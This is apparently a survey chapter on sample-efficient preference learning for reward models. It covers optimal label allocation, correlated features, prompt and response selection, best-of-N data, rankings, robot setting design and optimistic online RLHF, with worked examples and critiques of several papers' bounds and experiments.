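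The design is meant for a learner that can keep collecting labels until every sign is settled, and it can use a small budget poorly. The greedy rule is safer because it subtracts the gap instead of dividing by it. With 95 per cent intervals, it would leave roughly 7 of the 100 labels for accuracy, enough to get that sign right more than 99 times in 100.

Misordering a near-tie loses little on that pair, but the wrong weight that caused the mistake also affects pairs that differ more. If people slightly prefer short responses and the learner concludes the opposite, a policy trained on that reward may write longer and longer responses. At a weight of 0.05 per unit of length, a response that is 20 units too long loses 1 in reward, as much as it would lose by being half a unit less accurate. Learning the sign of a small weight can therefore matter more than ordering the near-tie correctly. This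 is a reason to compare responses that differ a lot in length, if the learner can obtain them, rather than to buy thousands of labels on responses that hardly differ.

Zhao and Jun tested the loss of reward more directly by using the learned weights to pick the best of eight responses. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored the ones each method picked. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three label budgets and with both scoring models. Measured as a fraction of each alternative's gain over picking at random, its lead was largest over selective sampling and smaller over the D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. No people judged the chosen responses, and Zhao and Jun did not train a policy on the learned rewards. They leave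 open how much a more accurate reward improves the language model that learns from it.

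## Choosing prompts, responses and situations to compare

The designs so far divide labels among a fixed set of candidate comparisons, but a learner can often influence which comparisons are available. It can pick the prompts, generate the responses differently, collect a ranking of several responses, or change the situation in which a robot acts. Each choice changes the feature differences z, which determine what the learner can infer from the labels.

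### Features that always move together

Suppose that, in the small instance with accuracy weight 2 and brevity weight 0.5, the language model only becomes more accurate by writing more. In every pair, one response is then one unit more accurate and one unit less brief, so z = (1, −1). The more accurate response wins with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818, and after n labels the information matrix is

M = 0.149n × [1 −1; −1 1]

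where the semicolon separates the two rows. The determinant is zero for every n, so the matrix has no inverse. Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives zero, which means that adding the same number to both weights changes no win probability. The labels only determine the difference between the weights, 1.5. The weights (2, 0.5), (1.5, 0) and (1, −0.5) fit equally well, although people like short answers under the first, don't care about length under the second and prefer long answers under the third. D-optimal design can't help, because the determinant is zero however the learner divides the labels.

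The learner can separate the two weights by intervening, which means changing one feature while holding the other fixed. For example, an editor could shorten a response without removing any facts, which gives a pair with z = (0, 1). After m labels on such pairs, the variance is 1/(0.235m) for the brevity weight and 1/(0.235m) + 1/(0.149n) for the accuracy weight. The original n labels therefore don't improve the estimate of the brevity weight, but they help estimate the accuracy weight once the brevity weight is known. With 50 labels of each kind, the standard errors are 0.47 for accuracy and 0.29 for brevity.

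Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as a problem of causal inference. The responses are treatments, the labels are outcomes, and separating the effects of two features requires every combination of them to occur in the data. Perfect correlation is rare, but a strong correlation still makes each label less informative. If two feature differences have correlation ρ and the label variance is roughly constant, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large as without the correlation. Truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63 in the UltraFeedback data, which would make the variance 1.7 times as large. A correlation of 0.9 would make it 5.3 times as large.

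To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets from UltraFeedback with different correlations between the truthfulness and instruction-following scores. They computed the labels with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, but the reward model received only the text. They then tested the model on new pairs from the same distribution and on pairs in which the two scores were negatively correlated.

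| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same distribution (%) | Accuracy, negative correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

A developer who checks the reward model only on ordinary held-out pairs would see a drop of less than two points and could easily miss the problem.

Letting annotators write their own prompts can create a similar correlation. Someone checking for harmful behaviour writes provocative prompts and judges the answers by how harmless they are, while someone who wants help does neither. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how closely the annotator's aim matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect, all three of their reward models scored below 55 per cent on mismatched cases, such as a help-seeker judging answers to a provocative prompt. Accuracy improved as the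 match weakened, and a network trained to ignore the type of prompt did better than the others. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would prevent the correlation.

The paper recommends targeted interventions on the responses but does not test any. These interventions are harder to carry out than they appear in the example, because a language model asked to shorten an answer may also drop a caveat or change the tone, and the learner then needs to measure those features too.

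### Which prompts to label

Developers usually draw prompts at random from a pool, so a rare kind of prompt may receive no labels. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that random sampling can leave a large loss of reward at the worst prompt. In the paper's example, every prompt has one better and one worse response. The difference in their features (better minus worse) is (1, 0) for every prompt but one, where it is (−½, √3/2). The true reward weights are (s, √3s), so the better response's reward is higher by s at every prompt.

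Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and a budget of 50 labels, and s = log 999 = 6.9, so that the better response wins 99.9 per cent of the time. There is about a 90 per cent chance that all 50 labels fall on ordinary prompts and favour the better response. The likelihood then keeps rising as the first weight grows. If the learner caps the length of the weight vector at its true value, 2s, the estimate is (2s, 0). This ranks the responses correctly at every ordinary prompt, but it predicts a gap of −s at the odd prompt, so the policy picks the worse response there and loses 6.9 in reward.

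For a pool of any size, this failure has a probability of at least 1 − 2n/m, where n is the number of labels and m the number of prompts. The result therefore applies when there are far fewer labels than prompts, and the problem disappears once random sampling has covered the pool several times. The average loss over all 1,000 prompts is also only 0.007. The example is a good reason to choose prompts actively if a mistake on a rare prompt would be serious, but a weaker one if only average quality matters.

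In this example, two labels are enough if they cover one ordinary prompt and the odd one, and the better response wins both times. The capped estimate then equals the true weights, which point exactly halfway between the two feature differences.

The algorithm that Das and colleagues propose, APO, chooses prompts and responses together:

1. Estimate the weights from all the labels so far.
2. Compute H, the information matrix at this estimate plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, which makes it invertible.
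3. For each prompt, find the two responses whose feature difference has the largest value of zᵀH⁻¹z.
4. Label the pair at the prompt where this value is largest.

When the budget runs out, APO averages all its past estimates and picks the response with the highest reward at each prompt. In the example, labeling one kind of prompt leaves the other kind more uncertain, so APO covers both within two labels. An earlier method by Mehta and colleagues selects only one of the two responses and draws the other at random. Das and colleagues object that a random response would almost always lose, so the label would reveal little.

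They prove that, with high probability, APO's loss at the worst prompt is at most of order

S^(3/2) d/√(κn)

up to logarithmic factors. Here S is the cap on the length of the weights, d is the number of features and κ is the smallest label variance that any allowed weights could give any pair. The bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts. However, it is very loose for their own example, where κ is about one in a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls below 6.9 only after about 200 million labels. The two theorems therefore don't show that APO beats random sampling at any particular budget, although the example itself makes that clear.

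For their experiments, Das and colleagues simplified the algorithm by leaving the label variances out of H and labelling the most uncertain pairs in batches. Its choices therefore no longer depend on the answers. It also doesn't update H within a batch, so it can fill a batch with similar pairs. With GPT-2 on film reviews, a reward model trained on 5 per cent of the pairs chosen this way was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 per cent. A policy trained with the reward from 10 per cent of the pairs won 60 per cent of its matches against one based on the random 40 per cent. The win rate was also 60 per cent with the small language model Gemma 2B on Anthropic's data, where each method used 2,000 labels.

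In these tests, Das and colleagues compared APO only with random selection and had other models, not people, judge the results. In the second test, they made more than half of the training pairs near-ties, which they expected to hurt random sampling. In Zhao and Jun's experiments, APO was less accurate than their greedy rule.

### How to generate the responses

Once the prompt is fixed, the learner can change the feature differences by generating the responses differently. In best-of-N sampling, a common method, a language model writes N responses, an annotator picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs when the annotator always identifies the best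 response.

The mathematics is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh draw from the language model, independent of the N candidates. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit then gives

r(y) = log [P_best(y)/P_base(y)] + constant

where P_base(y) is the probability that the language model writes y in a single draw and P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of N draws. Write F(y) for the probability that a draw is no better than y. If every individual response is rare, P_best(y) is approximately N F(y)^(N−1) P_base(y), so

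r(y) ≈ (N − 1) log F(y) + constant

The learned reward ranks responses correctly, but it depends only on a response's percentile among the draws, not on how much better it is than the others. Two responses of nearly equal quality get a large reward gap if many draws fall between them. The reward gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.6 for N = 2, 1.8 for N = 4 and 4.1 for N = 8. Changing N changes the scale of the reward, so policy training needs a different drift penalty.

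In practice, the rejected response comes from the same N candidates, so the chosen response is better in every pair. The fitted rewards then grow without limit unless the developer caps them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with a cap, the reward gaps approach those of the independent case as N grows, whether the rejected response is picked at random or is the worst candidate.

Larger gaps make the ranking more robust to estimation error, but a larger N also makes the comparisons less varied. Pukdee and colleagues measure variety by connectivity. For a linear reward, this is the smallest value over all directions u of

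uᵀAu / uᵀBu

where A is the average of zzᵀ over the training pairs and B is the average over the test pairs. Connectivity is zero if the training pairs contain no information about some direction that matters in the test, as happened with accuracy and brevity. Suppose there are five equally likely responses, and the developer pairs the best of N draws with the worst of another N. The share of pairs that match the very best response with the very worst is 15 per cent for N = 2 and 69 per cent for N = 8. As N grows further, the training data shrink to this one comparison.

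The loss is less severe when the rejected response is random. Almost every pair then contains the best response, but that response is still compared with all the others, so the data link all the responses indirectly. The paper's upper bound on connectivity therefore includes a term that doesn't shrink with N.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. On artificial data, N = 2 matched or beat larger values with 8,192 or more labelled pairs, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to ten points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, larger N again helped when there were few pairs. With many pairs this advantage disappeared, but small N never did better than large N. They suggest that connectivity matters less in the UltraFeedback experiment because the test pairs are not spread evenly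 over all responses.

Whether a large N saves work depends on how one counts labels. In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Finding the best of N in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons. The paper gives an upper bound of about log₂ N, which is the number of rounds. The 2,048 choices would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as the N = 2 data, and would need twice as many generated responses. A large N saves annotators' time here only if they can pick the best of sixteen faster than they can make four comparisons, which may be possible with images but seems unlikely with long texts.

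The formula for r(y) also implies that a developer can widen the gap between two kinds of response by having the language model produce more responses of intermediate quality, which moves the percentiles of the two kinds further apart. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 by making responses in certain quality bands more or less common. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially, as they had predicted. They had also expected adding near-correct solutions to help on school mathematics problems, but removing medium-scoring responses helped instead. Their explanation is that the language model's answers were already strong, so the medium-scoring ones were better than most of the wrong answers in the test. This is plausible, but it means that a developer has to know the scores of the test responses before applying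 the advice.

### Asking for a ranking

An annotator who has read several responses can rank them all, which provides information about several feature differences at once. The usual model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry. In this model, the annotator picks a response as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks from the rest in the same way until all are ranked.

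Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, design the shares λᵢ for lists of K responses instead of pairs. Their method, Dope, adds up zzᵀ over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs in each list and solves

choose λ to maximise det V, where V = Σᵢ λᵢ Σ zzᵀ

They prove a version of Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem for lists, which shows that the same design also minimises the largest total of zᵀV⁻¹z over the pairs in any one list. At the optimum, this total equals d. There is an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 lists, so 666 lists are enough for 36 features, no matter how large the pool is.

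The method leaves out the label variances, so it can choose all its lists before anyone answers. It also treats a ranking as if the annotator had made every pairwise comparison separately, which exaggerates how much a ranking reveals. If all K responses are equally good, the information in a full ranking is worth

2 × (1/2 + 2/3 + … + (K − 1)/K)

comparisons spread evenly over the same responses. This comes to 2.3 comparisons for three responses and 5.4 for five, although five responses form ten pairs. The exaggeration is the same for every list, so it doesn't affect the design in this case. But it matters when deciding whether to ask for rankings at all, since ranking five responses is only worthwhile if it takes less time than about five comparisons. If the annotator names only the best of K, the answer is worth 2(K − 1)/K comparisons, which is always less than two.

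Uniform sampling has the same weakness with lists as with prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which only one of L lists contains information about a particular feature. Uniform sampling gives that list 1/L of the labels, so the error bound grows with L, whereas the optimal design gives it half. Their error bound for rankings grows with K⁶, which seems to make longer lists worse. They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight, and the calculation above shows that longer rankings contain more information.

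On 2,000 Nectar questions with five answers each, Dope needed 150 rankings to match what the best alternative, an extension of APO, achieved with 500. On 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, it needed 300 labels instead of 1,000. A design that represented each list by the average of its responses' features did worse, as expected, because the average contains no information about how the responses differ. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the rankings with a Plackett–Luce model fitted to the real preferences, so the method's assumptions about annotators were guaranteed to hold.

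### Changing the situation

In robotics, the learner can also change the setting in which a movement takes place. Suppose two candidate sets of reward weights differ only in how much a delivery robot should avoid grass. If the shortest route is paved, both sets favour it, so z = 0 and comparing their best routes teaches nothing. If the learner turns part of that route into grass, one set favours a detour and the other does not, and the person's choice between the two routes shows which set is closer to the truth.

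*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. For each candidate setting, the program draws reward weights from those that remain plausible and keeps a few that point in very different directions. It computes the best movement under each and selects the pair of movements with the largest expected information gain. Bayesian optimisation then proposes the next setting to try by fitting a smooth curve to the gains found so far and looking where the predicted gain is high or uncertain. The person sees only the best pair from the best setting.

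In tests with ten simulated users, CRED varied the wind in a lunar landing game, rearranged the objects in a task of carrying coffee across a table, and changed the terrain in a delivery task. The final correlations between true and estimated rewards were 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, respectively. An alternative that kept the setting fixed and compared movements based on the current average estimate stopped improving at a correlation of about 0.6. Removing either CRED's search over settings or its use of rival reward weights lowered accuracy or slowed learning.

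Choosing settings at random usually did worse than searching for them, except in the delivery task, where random movements in random settings did about as well as CRED. These movements didn't have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to judge. Some of CRED's advantage over methods with a fixed setting therefore probably comes just from varying the setting.

In a study with 25 people, who each answered six questions per method and task, CRED's median correlation was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the delivery task, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random movements in random settings. The difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier and less tiring. However, Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study measured how well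 people could teach a given goal. The method also assumes that the same weights apply in invented and real settings. If someone minds grass only when it is wet, and wetness is not a feature, the weights learned in simulation may be wrong in real settings.

### Generating the questions for an image model

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) applies similar ideas to learning one person's taste in images. The program builds four prompts in six steps, each of which adds a phrase about the subject, mood, style, composition, lighting or detail to every prompt. At each step, an image model generates an image from each unfinished prompt, and the user picks the best image.

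The number of possible prompts is far too large to list as candidates. Schacht and colleagues instead optimise four policies, each of which gives the probability of choosing every phrase at every step. They assume that the user is equally likely to pick any of the four images, so the information in one choice is

average of φφᵀ − φ̄φ̄ᵀ

where φ̄ is the average of the four feature vectors. This is the spread of the images around their average, and with two images it reduces to the familiar ¼zzᵀ. The resulting problem has a single best value, which a standard algorithm can find by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. With about 5,000 phrases, this takes roughly ten minutes on one graphics processor. The algorithm can do all of this before the user answers anything, or repeat it between batches with the latest estimate.

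In simulations with known user weights, the designed questions recovered the weights more accurately than random ones. Schacht and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1-mini to act as a user with each of ten tastes. After 50 rounds of training, the learned weights predicted 60.4 per cent of its choices with designed questions and 51.1 per cent with random ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The difference ranged from a gain of 28 points for cyberpunk images to a loss of 23 points for forests, and random questions did better for three of the ten tastes. If the ten tastes are treated as a random sample, the average gain of 9.4 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is less than two standard errors from zero. The only evidence from people is a set of sample images from one participant.

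## Updating the estimate, the queries and the policy in turn

The best design usually depends on the reward weights that the labels are meant to reveal, so a learner that starts with the wrong weights can divide its labels badly. In the small instance, with an accuracy weight of 2 and a brevity weight of 0.5, the design for signs gives 12 of 100 labels to accuracy and 88 to brevity. A learner that starts with the two weights swapped gives brevity only 12 labels, which raises the chance of getting the sign of the brevity weight wrong from about 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. The swap would not affect a D-optimal design, which here splits the labels evenly whatever the weights are. How often the learner should revise its design therefore depends partly on the criterion it uses.

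### From a single batch to an update after every label

The simplest remedy is to choose a design that doesn't depend on the weights. Scheid and colleagues use a G-optimal design, which minimises the largest prediction variance, but ignore the label variances. They compute it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves a small share of the labels to the pair with the largest prediction variance. The learner then buys all the labels at once, fits the weights once and picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

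Ignoring the label variances loses little if no answer is very predictable. Scheid and colleagues assume that the weight vector and every response's feature vector have length at most one, so log-odds stay between −2 and 2 and label variances between 0.105 and 0.25. Ignoring the variances can then raise the largest prediction variance by a factor of at most 2.4. If the weight vector were five times as long, the factor could reach 5,500.

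They also prove that after T labels, the loss of reward at the worst prompt is at most of order d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no algorithm can improve on d/√T for every possible set of candidates and weights. The second result also covers algorithms that see each answer before choosing the next pair, so adaptation can't improve the worst-case rate. But the constants in the two bounds differ widely. With 768 features and a million labels, the lower bound is 0.0013 and the upper bound is 68, although the loss cannot exceed 2 under these assumptions. Neither result rules out an adaptive learner doing much better on ordinary data.

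A single batch requires the learner to see all the prompts first. If prompts arrive one at a time and the learner has to pick a pair for each before seeing the next, Scheid and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a small loss at the worst prompt, however many labels it collects. For example, the only pair that depends on some feature may appear once, and one noisy label isn't enough to determine the sign of that feature's weight.

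Another remedy is to spend part of the budget on a pilot batch, estimate the weights, and use that estimate to design the rest of the data collection. The size of the pilot is hard to choose. Suppose the learner in the small instance spends 20 of its 100 labels on a pilot, ten for each comparison. About one time in five, the shorter response wins at least eight of its ten comparisons, which makes the brevity weight look much larger than it is. With eight wins for brevity and nine for accuracy, the estimates are 1.39 and 2.20, and the design for signs divides the remaining labels in the ratio 41 to 59 instead of 12 to 88. A larger pilot would make this mistake less likely but leave fewer labels to divide. Averaging the criterion over all the weights that are still plausible, instead of using only the best estimate, also makes the design less sensitive to luck in the pilot.

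With repeated rounds, as in Zhao and Jun's first algorithm, the learner can correct such mistakes. Scheid and colleagues recommend this to labelling teams as a compromise between collecting a single batch, as their own method does, and updating after every label. Updating after every label uses the information soonest, but it keeps annotators waiting and makes the learner's uncertainty harder to calculate.

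### How adaptive choices affect confidence intervals

Choosing questions based on earlier answers can bias an ordinary average. Suppose annotators have no preference between responses A and B. The learner asks them to compare the pair once and moves on if A wins, but asks a second time if A loses. A's win share is then 100 per cent half the time, 50 per cent a quarter of the time and 0 per cent a quarter of the time. The average share is 62.5 per cent, although the true preference rate is 50 per cent.

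Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, compare confidence intervals for fixed and adaptive designs. They consider linear regression, in which each observation is a noisy number instead of a label. Both intervals extend a multiple of √(xᵀA⁻¹x) to either side of the estimate, where x is the feature vector of the candidate and A is the sum of xxᵀ over the observations. If the design doesn't depend on the answers, the multiple is about

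√(2 log(N/δ))

for N candidates and an error probability of δ. If the design may depend on them, the standard multiple is

√(d log((1 + t)/δ)) + S

after t observations, for features of length at most one, weights of length at most S and a penalty of strength one. The adaptive interval is wider by a factor of about √d.

The difference comes from the errors each interval has to cover. With a fixed design, the error for any one candidate is a weighted sum of independent noise terms, and covering all N candidates adds only a logarithm. An adaptive learner can accidentally keep choosing data that lets the noise build up in one direction. That direction isn't known in advance, so the interval has to allow for all d dimensions.

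With 768 features, 66,000 candidates, 100,000 observations, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the multiples are 5.3 and 107. The adaptive interval is about 20 times as wide, so a learner that relies on its guarantee would need roughly 400 times as many labels to get an interval of the same width. The guarantee reflects what statisticians can prove for every possible way of adapting, and an adaptive learner's actual errors are usually much smaller.

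Many algorithms avoid the wider interval by fixing the design within each round, as Lindner and colleagues do. The answers from earlier rounds determine which pairs to label next, but the interval uses only the current round's labels, which had no influence on the choice of pairs. If each round halves the error, it needs about four times as many labels as the one before, so discarding the earlier rounds loses only about a quarter of all the labels.

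A Bayesian learner can update its beliefs without this precaution. Given a prior and the Bradley–Terry model, its posterior over the weights depends only on the questions and answers, not on why it asked each question. But its intervals are only as reliable as the prior and the model, whereas the intervals above don't need a prior.

### Randomised exploration

In robotics, the learner can't simply pick two movements from a list, because it first needs policies that produce them. One approach is to search for the two policies whose average features differ most in a poorly known direction. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this search is computationally intractable, even in small problems with a finite number of situations. They replace it with random draws of the reward weights, an idea known as Thompson sampling.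 Their basic algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from all the labels so far by maximum likelihood, with a cap on their length.
2. Draw a random set of weights from a Gaussian around the estimate, with a covariance proportional to V⁻¹, where V is the sum of zzᵀ plus a multiple of the identity matrix.
3. Train a policy that is nearly optimal for the drawn weights, using any standard reinforcement learning method.
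4. Run this policy and the previous one, and ask a person which of the two resulting movements is better.

The draws vary most in the directions that the labels have covered least, so the learner explores without calculating which policy would be most informative. Suppose the learner in the small instance draws its weights from the Gaussian approximation with covariance M⁻¹. After 20 evenly split labels, about 22 per cent of the draws have a negative brevity weight, and on those draws the learner tries a policy that writes long responses. After 100 labels, only about 4 per cent do. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a wider distribution, because their proof requires a minimum chance of drawing weights that are too favourable.

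Their guarantee concerns regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with using the best policy from the start. With high probability, the regret after T rounds is at most of order

√(d³T/κ)

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is again the smallest possible label variance. The average loss per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T. A second version centres the draws on zero instead of on the estimate. It may run bad policies throughout, but the policy it finally returns has a loss of at most order √(d³/(κT)). This version suits a simulator, where bad movements do no harm.

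The basic algorithm needs a new policy and a new answer in every round. The improved version still trains a policy in each round, but it separates collecting movements from asking about them:

1. Keep the current estimate fixed. In each round, draw random weights, train a policy for them, and store one movement from it together with one from a reference policy.
2. Keep track of the matrix V that the learner would have if it labelled every stored pair once. Stop when its determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last update.
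3. Select pairs from the store one at a time, each time taking the pair that increases the determinant of the actual matrix most. The same pair may come up repeatedly.
4. Stop selecting when the actual determinant reaches the value from step 2, or when there are as many questions as stored pairs.
5. Collect all the answers in parallel, re-estimate the weights and train a new reference policy.

The learner saves labels in step 4. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix and the store contains nine copies of the brevity comparison and one accuracy comparison. Labelling all ten once would give V diagonal entries of 10 and 2 and a determinant of 20. If the learner alternates between the two comparisons instead, it reaches the same determinant after seven labels, with entries of 5 and 4. The saving disappears if the store is already balanced, and it depends on getting a fresh answer each time a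 question is repeated.

The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Suppose there are ten features of length at most one, 10,000 rounds and a discount factor of 0.99, and V starts at twice the identity matrix. If the learner waits for the determinant of V to double, it asks for labels at most about 220 times, and the regret bound rises only by a constant factor. Batching is not guaranteed to save labels, because in the worst case an algorithm needs on the order of T labels to keep regret at order √T, according to an earlier lower bound that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite.

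They tested the algorithms on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with answers generated from the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs, the basic algorithm, the batched version and the batched version with selected questions all performed nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the true reward. The version that selected its questions reached the highest reward and needed far fewer labels. The two batched versions differ only in the selection step, so this is good evidence that selection helps, but only on one easy task with simulated answers.

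The guarantee is of little use for long tasks because the reward of a movement adds up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and features and weights of length one, the total rewards of two movements can differ by as much as 200. The label variance κ for such a pair is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which makes the bound on regret enormous.

### Optimism when the policy writes the responses

A language model can collect its own comparisons by writing two responses, getting a label, updating itself and writing two more. Developers call this online learning from human feedback. In its simplest form, the method explores only through the randomness in the model's writing. A kind of response that the model hardly ever writes therefore gets very few labels, even if people would like it.

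Many online methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labels without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β, which implies that

r(x, y) = β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + constant

where π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives response y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model. The learner substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts the policy's probabilities directly.

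Optimism adds a reason to explore. Among all the rewards that fit the labels reasonably well, the learner acts on one that promises a very good policy. If the promise is true, the policy is good. If it's false, the new labels should show this and rule that reward out. (A learner with a safety limit during collection also has to be pessimistic about harm.)

With numerical rewards, trying an option measures the value that the learner was optimistic about. A label, by contrast, measures only a difference between two rewards. Optimistic methods therefore score a reward r by

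log-likelihood of the labels + η × (best achievable value under r − average reward of a baseline policy)

where η sets the strength of exploration, and the best achievable value includes the drift penalty. Without the baseline, the learner could increase its bonus by adding the same constant to every reward, which changes no win probability.

### Comparisons that leave the important gap unmeasured

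The bonus depends on how much the policy could outperform the baseline, but the learner may never compare the two. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses VPO, an optimistic method that draws both responses from the current policy. In the paper's example, response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The initial policy picks each with equal probability, while the baseline policy picks A more than half the time.

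With probability 4/9, neither of the first two responses is A. The label then contains no information about A, so the learner can assume anything about it. The bonus is largest if A is worthless and B or C has the highest possible reward, R, because assuming that A is excellent would help the baseline as well as the policy. The next policy therefore picks A with a probability of at most 1/(2 + exp(R/β)). Both of its responses are almost certain to be B or C, and comparing those doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how they compare with A, which is why the policy favoured them.

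The resulting lower bound says that, with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16 per cent, VPO's policy falls short of the best one by at least ½ in every round from the second up to

exp(R/β)/2

provided that R/β is at least 3. The shortfall includes the drift penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan mention that the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, found values of β around 0.01 to 0.02 to work best. At β = 0.02, the failure would last for more than 10²¹ rounds.

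The example shows a flaw in the method, but a learner with three options could easily avoid it by drawing 1 per cent of its responses at random. It would then find A after about 150 rounds on average. Random draws help a language model much less, because it can write far more responses than anyone could label.

One fix is to draw one response from the policy and the other from the baseline, so that the label measures the gap in the bonus, but this fails if the baseline is poor. In Li and Yan's second example, A has a reward of 0, B has R and C has R − 2, and the baseline is a starting model that almost always writes A. Both B and C nearly always beat A, so the labels can't be used to tell which of the two is better. Comparing B with C directly would settle this after about 10 labels, as in the accuracy comparison, which has the same reward gap.

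For this method, the lower bound holds for the smaller of exp(R)/2 and m rounds, where 1/m is the starting model's probability of writing B. This is about 11,000 rounds if R = 10 and m is at least that large. But the theorem only guarantees that the policy falls short by at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64, so it is much weaker than the first result.

Li and Yan address this by updating the baseline every round. The learner compares a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy, then updates its reward and policy using the current policy as the baseline. The next comparison therefore measures the gap that the learner was just optimistic about, and the baseline improves over time instead of remaining a weak starting model.

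They prove that the regret grows at most like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by a polynomial in R and the number of possible responses. This is the usual √T for β = 0 and T^(2/3) for β = 1. At β = 0.02 the exponent is 0.505, so the slower rate hardly matters for realistic penalties. The dependence on the number of responses is a bigger problem, because the theory treats each response separately, without features or prompts. With 1,000 possible responses and β = 0, the bound only becomes informative after about 10¹² rounds, even without its constants. The paper has no experiments, so it contributes the diagnosis and a principle for choosing opponents, not a tested method for language models.

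### Why guarantees grow exponentially with the reward range

Many guarantees for online methods also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range R, the largest possible gap between two rewards. The learner estimates win probabilities from labels and must convert them into rewards. This conversion multiplies a small error in a win probability by roughly 1/σ′(s), where s is the reward gap. This multiplier is 4 for a tie, about 150 for a gap of 5 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10.

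Suppose a good response has a reward of R, a slightly worse one has R − 1 and a poor one has 0. The learner can find out which of the first two is better directly, by comparing them with each other, or indirectly, by comparing each with the poor one. The table shows how many labels each method needs for a margin of two standard errors, with the indirect method's labels split in the best way between its two comparisons.

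| Reward range R | 1/σ′(R) | Labels, both against the poor response | Labels, against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 240 | 20 |
| 5 | 150 | 1,570 | 20 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 227,000 | 20 |

The exponential growth in the third column comes from comparing each good response with the poor one. When R = 5, the two good responses win 99.3 and 98.2 per cent of these comparisons, so almost every label is the same. If the good responses are compared with each other instead, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time for any R.

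Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this observation to remove the exponential factor. A good opponent would solve the problem, but the learner doesn't have one at the start. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, builds one in stages:

1. Use the starting model as the opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent. After each label, update the policy with a bonus for its predicted probability of beating the opponent.
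3. Make the resulting policy (a random mixture of the policies from all these rounds) the new opponent, and repeat.

The bonus in the second step uses win probabilities instead of rewards, so the learner doesn't have to convert between them. If the opponent is much worse than the best policy, the best policy beats it nearly every time, and after enough rounds the learned policy does almost as well. Its responses are then clearly better than the opponent's, although the learner may not know by how much. For example, a response that wins 73 per cent of the time has a reward one unit higher. After about R stages of such gains, the opponent is close to the best policy.

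From then on, win probabilities are informative about rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is better than its opponent by at most 1, its shortfall in reward compared with the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. The total number of labels needed to come within ε of the best reward is then at most of order

dR⁷/ε²

up to logarithmic factors and a term for the number of candidate rewards. Li and Yan had a similar aim, but they update the baseline in every round, while SE-POPO holds the opponent fixed for a whole stage.

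A polynomial bound is smaller than an exponential one only when R is large. R⁷ exceeds e^R until R reaches about 21, at which point the worse response would win about once in a billion comparisons. If the older bounds grow like e^(2R), the crossover is at about 7. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how the difficulty scales than to how many labels a developer would save.

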